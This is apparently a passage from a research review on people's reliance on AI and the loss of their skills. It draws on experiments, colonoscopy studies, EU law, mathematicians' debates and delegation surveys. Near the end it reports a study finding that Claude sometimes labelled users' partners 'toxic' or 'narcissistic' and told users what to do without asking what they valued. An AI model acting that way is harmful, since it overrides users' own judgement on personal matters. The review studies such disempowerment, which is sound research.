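Muting usually helped, even though it looks like algorithm aversion after one memorable mistake. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have with their AI teammates active throughout. Compared with the best possible timing in hindsight, teams muted too late in 73% of cases and too early in 18%. The late mutes were usually only slightly late, but the early ones silenced a useful teammate about ten questions too soon on average, in games of only 20.

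The contrast with the film questions is partly due to how over-reliance is defined. Gor and colleagues count it only when a team gives up a correct answer. In about half of their decisions, the team had no answer or little confidence in one, and it then took an AI answer 96.3% of the time. The AI was wrong in about a quarter of these cases, but these errors don't count towards the 1.7%. Marcoccia and colleagues' participants often didn't know the answer either and took the AI's. This helped the quiz players because their AI teammates were right about three times in four when the team was unsure, but it hurt the film-question participants because their AI was almost always wrong.

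## What happens to a person's skills when AI does the work correctly?

The people who answered film questions with AI did badly because its answers were almost always wrong. But in several experiments, people who practised a task with AI did worse than others once they had to work alone, even when the AI had given them correct solutions. Most of these researchers tested people within minutes or days, so their results mainly show that people learned less. There is much less evidence that people lose skills they already had, and two studies of doctors who used AI had different results.

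### Practising with an assistant that has the answers

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 1,222 people in the US. In the first, participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the correct answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip problems, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

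The second experiment repeated this with better controls. The third used reading questions from practice tests for the SAT, a US college entrance exam. The table shows how people did on the final three problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions, better controls | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
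| 3. Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the difference. Liu and colleagues wanted to exclude people who couldn't do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. People with AI could pass that test by copying its answers. This rule and a simple attention check removed 43 of the 163 people without AI, presumably including the weakest, but only 6 of the 191 people with AI.

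In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with a short test before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, and removed it at the same point as the AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, which was still statistically significant (p = 0.019). The difference in skipping was not significant (p = 0.239).

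In all three experiments, the extra skipping is about half as large as the gap in problems solved, so up to half of the gap may come from people not trying. This seems especially likely for the reading questions, because getting help with five of them doesn't make anyone a noticeably worse reader. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone feels like more effort than before. People might persist longer if something depended on the result.

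After the second experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used it. The 61% who mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. Participants chose for themselves what to ask for, so this doesn't show that hints are harmless. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used the AI at all, so they had practised in much the same way as the control group, yet they solved 89%. Unless this was luck (there were only 37 of them), they were more able or more determined to begin with. People who ask for hints may differ in the same way from people who ask for answers. All the groups did similarly on the test beforehand, but it had only three problems, all easy.

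The AI gave these participants correct solutions, so by the narrow definition they didn't over-rely on it. Whether they delegated something they should have kept depends on whether they had a reason to practise fractions. People earning about $3 for an online study probably had no such reason, but students do.

### Students and programmers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a study of nearly 1,000 high school mathematics students in Turkey. Some practised with GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and others with GPT Tutor, which used guidance from teachers and withheld answers. GPT Base raised grades on the practice problems by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. In a later exam without AI, students who had used GPT Base got grades 17% lower than students who had never had AI. Students who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this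 harm, but their much larger gains in practice apparently didn't lead to better exam grades.

Unlike the assistant in Liu's experiments, GPT Base made mistakes. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, students copied its flawed answers without fully understanding the material, and misjudged how much they had learned. Its mistakes may therefore have caused some of the harm.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers, most of them junior, to write code using Trio, a programming library that was new to them. The half who had an AI assistant learned less. They averaged 50% on a quiz minutes later, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic, the AI company where both researchers work. They finished about two minutes faster on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

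*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a paper on elite skill formation, reports this result as a 17% reduction, but the scores differ by 17 percentage points, which is about a quarter of the higher score. Developers who delegated the coding to the AI scored lowest, though they too had chosen to work that way.

These experiments were short, and participants knew they were in a study. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) looked for similar effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which students must solve by manipulating a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle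 school, with no detectable change in Grade 5.

Rismanchian and colleagues then examined a college placement test on the same platform. When someone supervised the test, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems (95% confidence interval 2% to 44%). A student who would once have got 60% of word problems right would now get about 53%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students used AI during the test.

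The fall in supervised results and the rise in unsupervised ones could have separate causes, although the researchers argue that only AI could plausibly explain both. Students might have become worse at word problems for some other reason, such as weaker reading, which would lower their supervised results while AI still raised their unsupervised ones. Supervised results on the two kinds of problem had followed similar trends before ChatGPT, which counts against this explanation. Still, the researchers never observed anyone using AI, and their study times and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS.

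### Studies that found no harm

Other researchers have found no harm to learning, or even a benefit. In a Stanford review from November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues counted 52 studies of AI in education that could test cause and effect. They conclude that AI seems better for learning when it explains material or guides practice than when it does students' work for them, but that neither use helps consistently.

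In one of these studies, by Contractor and Reyes, 211 US undergraduates learned about an unfamiliar technical topic. Those who used AI knew more than those who used traditional resources, both immediately afterward and a week later. In another, Cao and colleagues gave 199 college students feedback from GPT-5. Students who immediately received the answer with an explanation did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This result conflicts with the success of GPT Tutor, but Walker and colleagues point out that GPT Tutor used guidance from teachers, while the hints in Cao's study came from AI. Good teaching may therefore matter more than whether a chatbot withholds the answer.

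*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment more like Liu's, because the simulated AI was always right. In it, 124 people solved puzzles by putting six objects in order. During the middle phase, some could give up a fraction of a point to have the AI reveal one object's position. In the final phase, without AI, people who had previously had help for a small point deduction placed objects as accurately as those who had not had help, but took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle instead of 92.

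This is a fairly weak test of the harm, because 33 of the 82 people who could ask for help never did. The assistant also left more work to the person than Liu's did, since each request revealed only a sixth of the answer. People who spent more of their time working alone before asking for help improved more, but the number of requests did not predict improvement. As with Liu's hint-seekers, people chose how to work, so this does not prove that thinking first causes the improvement.

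Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, describes another null result. Karny and colleagues (2024) found that AI helped people in a decision-making task while they had it, but detected no change in their skill afterwards.

### Missed learning and lasting loss

A person has lost a skill if she does worse without AI than she did before she started using it. Suppose a student scores 60 on a test without AI, practises with AI for a month, and then scores 95 with it and 70 without it. She scores 25 points lower without AI, but that doesn't show a loss of skill, because her score without it is still above 60. If she would have scored 80 after practising alone, she has missed 10 points of learning, but she is still better than when she started.

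Trattner makes these distinctions in a proposal for testing AI fact-checking tools. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* uses "never-skilling" when a novice never becomes good at something, and "deskilling" only when an expert gets worse. Bastani's and Shen's results concern missed learning because their participants were studying new material.

It is not clear how long such effects last. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately and say they don't know whether the impairment would persist for hours or days. In a small study by Gardella and colleagues, included in Walker and colleagues' review, 22 programmers repeated tasks alone about a week after doing them with either an AI assistant or a human partner. Performance fell more among those who had worked with AI. Walker and colleagues say the research doesn't yet show whether gains from learning with AI last.

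A working paper by Strömberg and colleagues (2026), which Trattner summarises, covers a much longer period. Using 30 months of data on 26,811 secondary students in China, they estimate that adopting AI raised homework scores but lowered scores in closed-book exams, and later in entrance exams. This suggests that the harm can last, but the students were not randomly assigned to use AI. The estimate assumes that, without AI, adopters' scores would have changed in the same way as those of students who had not yet adopted it.

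Evidence that people lose established skills is older and comes from aviation. Trattner cites a 2014 study by Casner and colleagues in which skills that pilots rarely practised had deteriorated, especially mental ones such as navigating and remembering procedures. Bainbridge feared something similar for plant operators in 1983.

### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI can weaken experts' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspected growths on the screen. The doctors then used the software on some days but not others. In the three months before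 the centres introduced it, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of the 648 examinations they did without the software, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This before-and-after comparison had no control group of doctors who continued without AI. Sánchez's review found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in this study, but Sánchez lists seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients among the other possible explanations for the fall in the detection rate. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

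Other results in the paper are less worrying. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found eight cancers in the second period compared with six in the first. The software's benefit may also outweigh the loss. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If the estimates of this gain and the loss are both right, a clinic that used AI in more than about 43% of examinations would find adenomas in more patients overall.

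A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. A polyp is a growth that may or may not be an adenoma.

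| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that their doctors had stopped using it, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. They suggest the loss may be temporary. Even a temporary loss could matter if the software broke down, because the doctors would have been relying on it the day before.

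The Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss of skill for several reasons. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. The less experienced doctors had an average of about 17 months between the first and last phases, and ordinary practice in that time could have hidden a decline. Pedersen and colleagues also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 mm.

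Two other studies are reassuring but also have limitations. According to Pedersen and colleagues, Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' detection without AI didn't decline over three years, although the doctors may have been improving anyway. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who had trained with AI later did better without it than those trained conventionally, but the study included only six people.

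### The calculator objection

Losing a skill isn't always a harm. Few people mind that calculators have made them slower at long division. If AI does a task reliably, people who can no longer do it may have lost nothing they need. A manager whose AI assistant converts prices from dollars to euros has no reason to practise the arithmetic. On this view, researchers who take the AI away before testing people are measuring an ability those people will rarely use.

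Ibrahim and colleagues largely accept this for what they call narrow deskilling, such as losing mental arithmetic to calculators. Calculators are highly reliable, mental arithmetic is a well-defined skill, and mistakes usually do little harm. But they think chatbots could cause broad deskilling, which would affect several connected abilities, such as reasoning, writing and judgement. They consider this worse because chatbots aren't yet reliable in all these areas, and because people need these abilities for many other tasks, including evaluating information.

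The argument from reliability will weaken as AI improves, and it doesn't apply to tasks that AI already does correctly. The argument that some abilities support others is stronger. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about education, that a student who leaves fractions to a calculator and never understands them can't go on to algebra. This is a good reason for a child to practise fractions, but a weaker one for an adult who has already learned algebra or will never use it.

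Rismanchian and colleagues reply to the objection by looking at how much of the task a student hands over. With a calculator, she still has to decide what to calculate, so she hands over only the arithmetic. If she pastes a whole word problem into a chatbot, she hands over the reasoning too. The distinction is helpful, but it depends on how people use a tool as well as on the tool itself, since a student can ask a chatbot just to multiply two numbers.

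So far there is little direct evidence of broad deskilling. Liu and colleagues tested people on the same skill they had just practised, either fractions or reading, so their results can't show whether AI help with one task weakens performance on another. Giving up more easily could affect many kinds of work, but they measured it only on the same kind of problem, minutes after people had used the AI. Researchers could test for a broader effect by giving people AI for one task and then measuring how long they persist with an unrelated one.

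### How lost skill weakens checking

Even people who always have AI available need some skill to check it. Hamsa Bastani told Knowledge at Wharton, her business school's magazine, that people who use AI as a crutch may not develop the skills they need to use it effectively later. Shen and Tamkin focused their quiz on the skills they thought mattered most for overseeing AI-written code, including debugging (finding and fixing errors). The developers who had used AI were furthest behind the other group on the debugging questions, which tested the skill they would most need when AI made a mistake.

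*AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026) describes how the same thing could happen to surgeons. An experienced surgeon can compare an AI recommendation with her years of cases, but a trainee who sees the AI's fracture classification and treatment plan before forming her own may have nothing to compare them with. The article is an editorial and reports no data of its own, but it fits the mammogram experiment, in which very experienced radiologists were right about twice as often as the others when the suggestion was wrong.

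Losing skill can also make checking less worthwhile. In the contract example, a check cost the manager $5 and was worth $6 because she had a 60% chance of noticing a wrong date. If that chance fell to 40%, the check would be worth only $4. She would then have good reason to skip it, and skipping it would give her even less practice. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a related feedback loop in which people who depend on AI become less able to judge how far to trust it.

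Undesirable delegation can lead to automation bias. While the AI is right, nobody sees any errors, but the person is losing the ability to recognise one. When the AI makes a mistake, she may not look at the contrary evidence, or may not understand it. This would still be automation bias by Jovchevski and colleagues' definition if her role calls for the skill she has lost.

None of these researchers tested the whole sequence. To do so, they would have to give some people correct help for a while, have others practise alone, and then see which group accepted more wrong advice.

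Even if the sequence is real, AI could improve faster than people's checking declines. Suppose an AI system is wrong 2% of the time and a user catches 60% of its errors, so 0.8% of its outputs contain a mistake she misses. If the system's error rate falls to 0.5% and she now catches only 20% of the errors, she misses a mistake in 0.4% of outputs. But if she loses that much skill and the system doesn't improve, the share of outputs with a missed mistake doubles from 0.8% to 1.6%.

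## Which work should stay with a person even if AI does it well?

Delegating a task to AI can be undesirable even when the AI does it well, because the person loses a skill she needs. Philosophers, lawyers and mathematicians have given other reasons, which would apply even if she kept her skills and the AI made no mistakes. She may owe someone her own judgement, want to make the decision herself, need to understand the answer, or value doing the work. Each of these reasons applies to only some tasks, and the first three usually still allow AI to do much of the work.

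### What the accurate review lacks

The manager who signed an accurate AI-written performance review couldn't have answered her colleague's questions about it, because she hadn't thought about his work.

If she had read the draft, gone through the project records, decided what she thought of his year and found that she agreed with every sentence, she would have signed the same text, but she could have answered his questions. Because the text is the same in both cases, a more accurate AI would not make up for the work she skipped.

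### What a decision-maker owes the person affected

Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who make high-stakes decisions about others have a duty to exercise their own judgement. They start from a common objection to autonomous weapons. Human life has a worth that demands recognition, a machine can't recognise it, and so a person must make a moral judgement before anyone uses lethal force. Keeping a person in the process achieves this only if she actually judges. Their argument then runs roughly as follows:

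1. Someone who makes a decision with grave consequences for another person must be able to justify it by reasons that bear on that case.
2. An operator who sees evidence against a system's output and follows the output anyway can say only that the system has usually been right.
3. That is a reason to trust the system, and says nothing about the person affected.
4. So the operator has failed in the duty.

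They even suggest that an error made this way is morally worse than the same error by a system openly authorized to decide alone. This is plausible if the people affected were told that a person would decide, because they were also misled.

The argument is about operators who have evidence that the system is wrong. The manager had no such evidence, and the review was right, so the argument needs two more premises to cover her case.

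The duty seems to apply even when the decision turns out to be correct. For example, a judge who acquits an innocent defendant by tossing a coin has still not given him a fair trial.

The other is that signing alone doesn't make the AI's reasons the signer's own. This is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a program that outputs a score, because a chatbot can give reasons about the case itself. The AI might write in the review that the colleague finished three projects on time, and the manager can repeat that. But if she has never considered whether those projects were difficult, she can't say whether finishing them on time deserves praise. A fair test is whether she would change the review if she learned that one of its reasons was false, and whether she could answer a question it doesn't address.

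Jovchevski and colleagues allow an operator to follow the system as long as she reflects critically on the decision and makes it her own. So the duty, if it exists, requires the manager to form a view of her colleague's work, but she doesn't have to write the review. The duty is presumably weaker for her than for the operator, since they limit it to decisions about fundamental human interests. A yearly review can affect someone's pay or cost him his job, but most don't.

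An article in MIT Sloan Management Review argues more broadly that judgement draws on imagination, reflection and empathy, and therefore has a moral dimension that calculation lacks. But that describes judgement at its best. A manager with 40 reviews to finish by Friday may not use much imagination or empathy, so it is fairer to compare AI with the judgement people would actually get.

### What if people would rather have the accurate decision?

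The people affected might not want a human judgement if it is worse than the AI's. Suppose a company pays bonuses for good work, and managers get 10 in every 100 decisions wrong while an AI system gets 2 wrong. If the company insists that managers decide, eight more people in every 100 get the wrong bonus, so many employees would choose the AI.

This is a strong objection, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept part of it. They agree that deferring to a much better system can be rational, and they say human intervention may even be undesirable in such cases. A patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis available isn't wronged if she gets it from a machine.

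But it is up to the employees whether to give up their claim to a human judgement, so the manager can't do it for them just to save herself two days a year. Often, they can have a human judgement and still use the AI. The AI could calculate the bonus, and the manager could learn the reasons, discuss them with the employee, and correct the result if he tells her something the records left out.

When a system is much more accurate but nobody can extract its reasons, people have to choose between accuracy and knowing the reasons. For a diagnosis, accuracy probably matters more, because the patient mainly wants to get well. The choice is less clear for a performance review, because part of the point is that a manager pays attention to someone's work, and there may be no single correct amount of praise.

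### The right to a human decision in European law

EU law recognises a claim of this kind. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Someone refused a loan by a computer could invoke this right even if its assessment of her finances was correct. The right has exceptions, including one for people who explicitly consent, which fits the idea that they can give up their claim.

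Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, examined whether patients could use Article 22 of the GDPR to refuse automated medical decisions. She reports that legal scholars have severely criticised the article for having little practical effect. One difficulty is that it covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a bank employee approves whatever the computer recommends, the bank can say that a person decided.

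The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that gap in December 2023, when it first interpreted Article 22, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Having a person sign off at the end is therefore not always enough to avoid Article 22.

The boundary can be unclear in medicine. Van Kolfschooten describes assisting systems, such as a program that classifies a skin lesion and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Other systems sort images and show a doctor only the borderline ones. A few could eventually act alone, such as an insulin pump that learns a patient's habits. Article 22 applies most clearly to the pump. The sorting system is harder to place because a doctor is involved in the service but never sees most patients' images.

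A right to refuse also has limited value if there is no other option. Van Kolfschooten points out that patients' general right to refuse treatment doesn't guarantee them an alternative without AI. The EU's AI Act gives people affected by AI a right to an explanation of individual decisions, but excludes decisions made with AI medical devices.

The manager's colleague would probably struggle to use Article 22 because his manager signed the review. Unless the review affected his pay or his job, its effects might also not be significant enough for the article to apply. The law also can't guarantee the careful thought he missed, because a person can take part in a decision without thinking much about it.

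### Does delegating make a decision less one's own?

Deference might also harm the person who defers. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that following a system against the evidence can undermine autonomy, which requires people to act on their own beliefs and values. They base this argument on two philosophical accounts of autonomy.

On procedural accounts, whether an action is autonomous depends on how the person formed the beliefs and desires behind it, and whether those fit together. Jovchevski and colleagues imagine a program that classifies a lung nodule as benign. The radiologist notices the nodule's irregular edges and knows that the patient has a long history of smoking. Both are established warning signs, so he concludes that the nodule is probably not benign. He discharges the patient anyway because he regards the program as the higher authority. He has acted against his own belief,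 so the action isn't autonomous.

As they acknowledge, this doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and trusts the program more than himself, because he is also acting on a belief. For such cases they add that autonomy requires the capacity to revise one's beliefs. One mistake by the program needn't lower his trust. But if he repeatedly gives up right answers for its wrong ones and never trusts it less, there is reason to doubt that he is using that capacity.

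The first of these arguments would apply to the radiologist even if the nodule turned out to be benign, because he would still have acted against his own belief. Neither argument applies to the manager, because she held no belief that conflicted with the review, and an assistant that never makes mistakes gives her no reason to revise her trust.

Substantive accounts of autonomy also require certain attitudes towards oneself. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that people who defer to a system despite contrary evidence may no longer see themselves as legitimate authorities on their own work. The researchers blame workplaces as much as individuals. Staff may have to justify in writing why they departed from a system's recommendation, but not why they followed it. They also get less practice at judging for themselves, and they see that the system is usually right. People may also overestimate machines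 from the start. In a 1998 experiment by Dijkstra and colleagues, 84 students considered identical reasoning more objective and rational when they thought it came from a computer system than from a human adviser.

This argument could apply to the manager. After signing three years of accurate AI reviews, she may come to feel that her own opinion of her staff no longer counts. But believing that a machine is better at something isn't a failure of self-respect if the belief is true, and nobody needs to feel like an authority on converting dollars to euros. The argument therefore works only if she ought to see herself as an authority on the decision. It is most convincing for questions about what she values or how she wants to live, because the right answer to those depends partly on what she herself thinks.

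One could reply that adults may decide for themselves what to delegate. Someone who knowingly lets AI plan all her meals has chosen how to spend her time, and it would be odd to protect her autonomy by overruling that choice. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of how people use Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) also say that deference isn't inherently a problem, noting that adults sometimes voluntarily give others authority over them.

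The reply works for most private matters, but it doesn't cover what people owe to others. The manager's freedom to arrange her own time doesn't settle what her colleague can expect. The reply also doesn't apply when people never make the choice, which is often the case. Someone can become overdependent one small task at a time, without deciding to stop judging for herself.

### Could the AI be part of her own thinking?

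A more radical objection is that using a tool isn't delegation, because the tool is part of the person's mind. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this idea in 1998 with the example of Otto, who has memory loss and writes what he needs to know in a notebook. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he already had a belief about a museum's address before he looked it up. By analogy, if the manager's assistant is part of how she thinks, its judgement of her colleague might be hers.

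In their example, Otto always has the notebook with him, can easily find what he needs in it, trusts it automatically, and wrote the information down because he had consciously accepted it. The manager's assistant could have the first three features, but it lacks the fourth because the manager had never considered what the review says about her colleague.

Clark and Chalmers weren't sure that the fourth feature was necessary. But without it, their theory has the strange implication that the more automatically someone accepts a chatbot's answers, the better the case for calling them her own thoughts. Adopting them with minimal scrutiny would then count as thinking for herself.

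We can treat a person and her AI as a unit for some purposes without settling what a mind is. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) propose a workplace test in which candidates use a live AI assistant. Assessors would mark the finished work regardless of who wrote which part, but test the candidate's understanding with the AI switched off.

They have a good reason to test both. If a candidate can pass a task by submitting the AI's answer, passing reveals little about the candidate. In their model, the information a task gives about the candidate is multiplied by 1 − c/P, where c is the AI's success rate alone and P is the candidate's success rate with the AI. The task therefore gives no information when the two rates are equal. If the AI alone succeeds 80% of the time and a candidate using it succeeds 90% of the time, the task gives only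 about a ninth of the information it would give if copying never worked.

Similarly, an excellent review is no evidence that the manager knows anything about her colleague if the assistant would have written an equally good one without her.

### Having the answer without understanding it

A third argument is that understanding is valuable in itself, and that a correct answer doesn't provide it. Mathematics offers the clearest examples, because AI can now solve major open problems and a computer can check the proofs.

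In September 2026, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI has these abilities but object to AI companies using famous problems as benchmarks. They see conceptual understanding as the primary goal of mathematics, and solving problems as only a means to it and a proxy for it.

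The proxy used to work because a famous problem usually needed new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying those ideas until, ideally, a student could learn them from a textbook. AI can produce the solution without this process, and the signatories fear that a large number of results showing only whether a statement is true could harm the field. They also raise questions about plagiarism and rushed announcements, but those concern how companies behave, while the argument about understanding would apply even to a flawless, properly cited proof.

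The philosopher Alison Hills makes a related argument about moral questions. Suppose a reliable friend tells someone that eating meat is wrong, and she takes the friend's word for it. She may know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out what follows in a different case. Hills argues that understanding matters because it lets people do the right thing for the right reasons. The manager is in a similar position if the assistant tells her that a review is fair. She may be entitled to believe it, but she won't know what would have made the review unfair.

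Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replies to the medallists in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). He agrees that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says nobody understands everything. Mathematicians routinely use theorems they don't fully understand. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a landmark result in algebra, fills thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one person can fully absorb. Nguyen adds that determining longitude was once a great scientific challenge, and nobody regrets that satellite navigation has made it easy.

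He is right that individuals can be selective, but the longitude example supports him less well. Sailors calculated longitude to find out where they were, so they lost nothing they wanted when a device took over. The medallists say that understanding is the goal of mathematics. Whether they are right depends on what the result is for. A machine-checked proof can satisfy an engineer who needs to know that a formula holds, but not a mathematician who wants to know why.

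M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees in the same article that understanding is valuable, but thinks the medallists are too easy on their own profession. Universities have long judged mathematicians by how many papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing what universities reward.

Even if understanding is the goal, people needn't find every proof themselves. Mathematicians have always learned from other people's proofs, and they can study an AI's proof in the same way. The signatories themselves say that AI could enhance and accelerate genuine understanding. Their argument shows that somebody has to do the work of understanding, but not that the problems must be reserved for people.

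STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has turned roughly this idea into a rule. According to its *Explaining the New Policies*, AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For its 2027 meeting, STOC lets authors use AI freely but expects them to disclose how they used it. It also requires a video in which at least one author explains the work. Under the *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and cover the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the hardest steps. AI may help with the slides, but a listed author has to give the talk and appear on screen.

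The organisers' reason is that people attend a conference to learn from each other, and a talk is little use if the speaker can't answer basic questions about the paper. Reviewers still mainly judge the paper and don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. So a paper with a correct and important result could be rejected because its authors can't explain it.

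### Work that people value for the doing

Some activities matter to people apart from what they produce. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years, but people still play, because a player who let a program choose her moves would no longer be playing, even if the moves were better. This reason for doing something yourself holds however good AI becomes, but it applies only to people who value the activity, and it doesn't oblige them to continue.

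Often the doing is valuable partly because of what people learn from it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who has a Fields Medal but didn't sign the declaration, gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026). At about 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, which implies among other things that two positive whole-number cubes never add up to a third. He began by listing the differences between successive cubes, then the differences between those differences:

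- Cubes: 1, 8, 27, 64, 125
- First differences: 7, 19, 37, 61
- Second differences: 12, 18, 24
- Third differences: 6, 6

He discovered that the same thing happens with other powers. If you start with nth powers and keep taking differences, you eventually get n × (n − 1) × … × 1 over and over. He didn't prove the theorem, and Euler had settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. If someone had given the boy Euler's proof, he would have had a correct answer to his question but might not have made this discovery.

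The manager may have no such reason to write reviews, especially if she finds them tedious. But if she is writing to a colleague whose father has died, it matters to him too that she writes the letter herself. An assistant might write a better one, but he would value hers partly because she took the trouble to write it.

### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 US adults who had used AI. The researchers wrote descriptions of 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each participant rated one task from each area. The main question was how much of the task they would want AI to do if it could do all of it. Participants wanted AI to do the entire task in 15.0% of answers and none of it in 16.0%.

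On a scale from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (the entire task), people on average wanted AI to do the most for travel (2.40) and communication (2.37). The average was 1.96 for tasks at work, 1.93 for creative work and 1.51 for mental health and emotional support, where people wanted no AI at all in 31.8% of answers.

These answers don't show which tasks people would keep if AI did them well, because the question described AI that could do the whole task, but not necessarily as well as a person. People trusted AI least with mental health, so some of their reluctance there may come from a fear of bad advice.

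Wheeler and colleagues asked how much people worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling if AI could do the task. Those who worried more wanted less automation, but the relationship was weak. An extra point of worry on a five-point scale was associated with 0.08 points less automation, while an extra point of trust was associated with 0.47 points more. How far a task affected people's identity, or the well-being of those they cared about, made no clear difference to how much automation they wanted once the researchers accounted for the other factors.

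They also report that people often wanted to leave much of the work to AI but keep some involvement, oversight or final authority. One participant wanted an assistant to find appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any. However, only 8.8% of the written answers they could classify explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say. Others may have taken that control for granted, and people who wanted no AI at all weren't asked this question. The sample was also friendly to AI, with 61.9% viewing it positively, so the general public might want to keep more for themselves.

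Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan, for *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*. Nine accepted AI drafts or substantial help with lesson plans, but none let AI draft the learning objectives, and eleven didn't use it to encourage or emotionally support students. The teachers generally handed over work when they could check the output against an outside standard for a correct result, such as a textbook or marking guide.

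Several teachers at government schools didn't use AI to mark quizzes, even when they had an answer key, because they expected students to look for evidence of the teacher's own effort. They would have kept this work even if AI had marked every answer correctly. But Farooq and colleagues interviewed only one student, from a private school, so they can't show whether students at government schools felt the same way.

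### How often people hand over value judgements

Sharma and colleagues, whose two lead authors were working at Anthropic at the time, looked for more troubling kinds of delegation in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Because they could rarely see what users did afterwards, they mostly rated how likely a conversation was to disempower the user. For value judgements, they looked for users who delegated moral questions to the AI.

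The most common kind of severe case, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000, so severe cases involving value judgements were rarer still. Rates were much higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. In some of these conversations, Claude called people "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users what to do about a relationship without asking what mattered to them.

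Some users asked the AI for romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them with few or no changes. Some who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They could have the same complaint about a well-written message.

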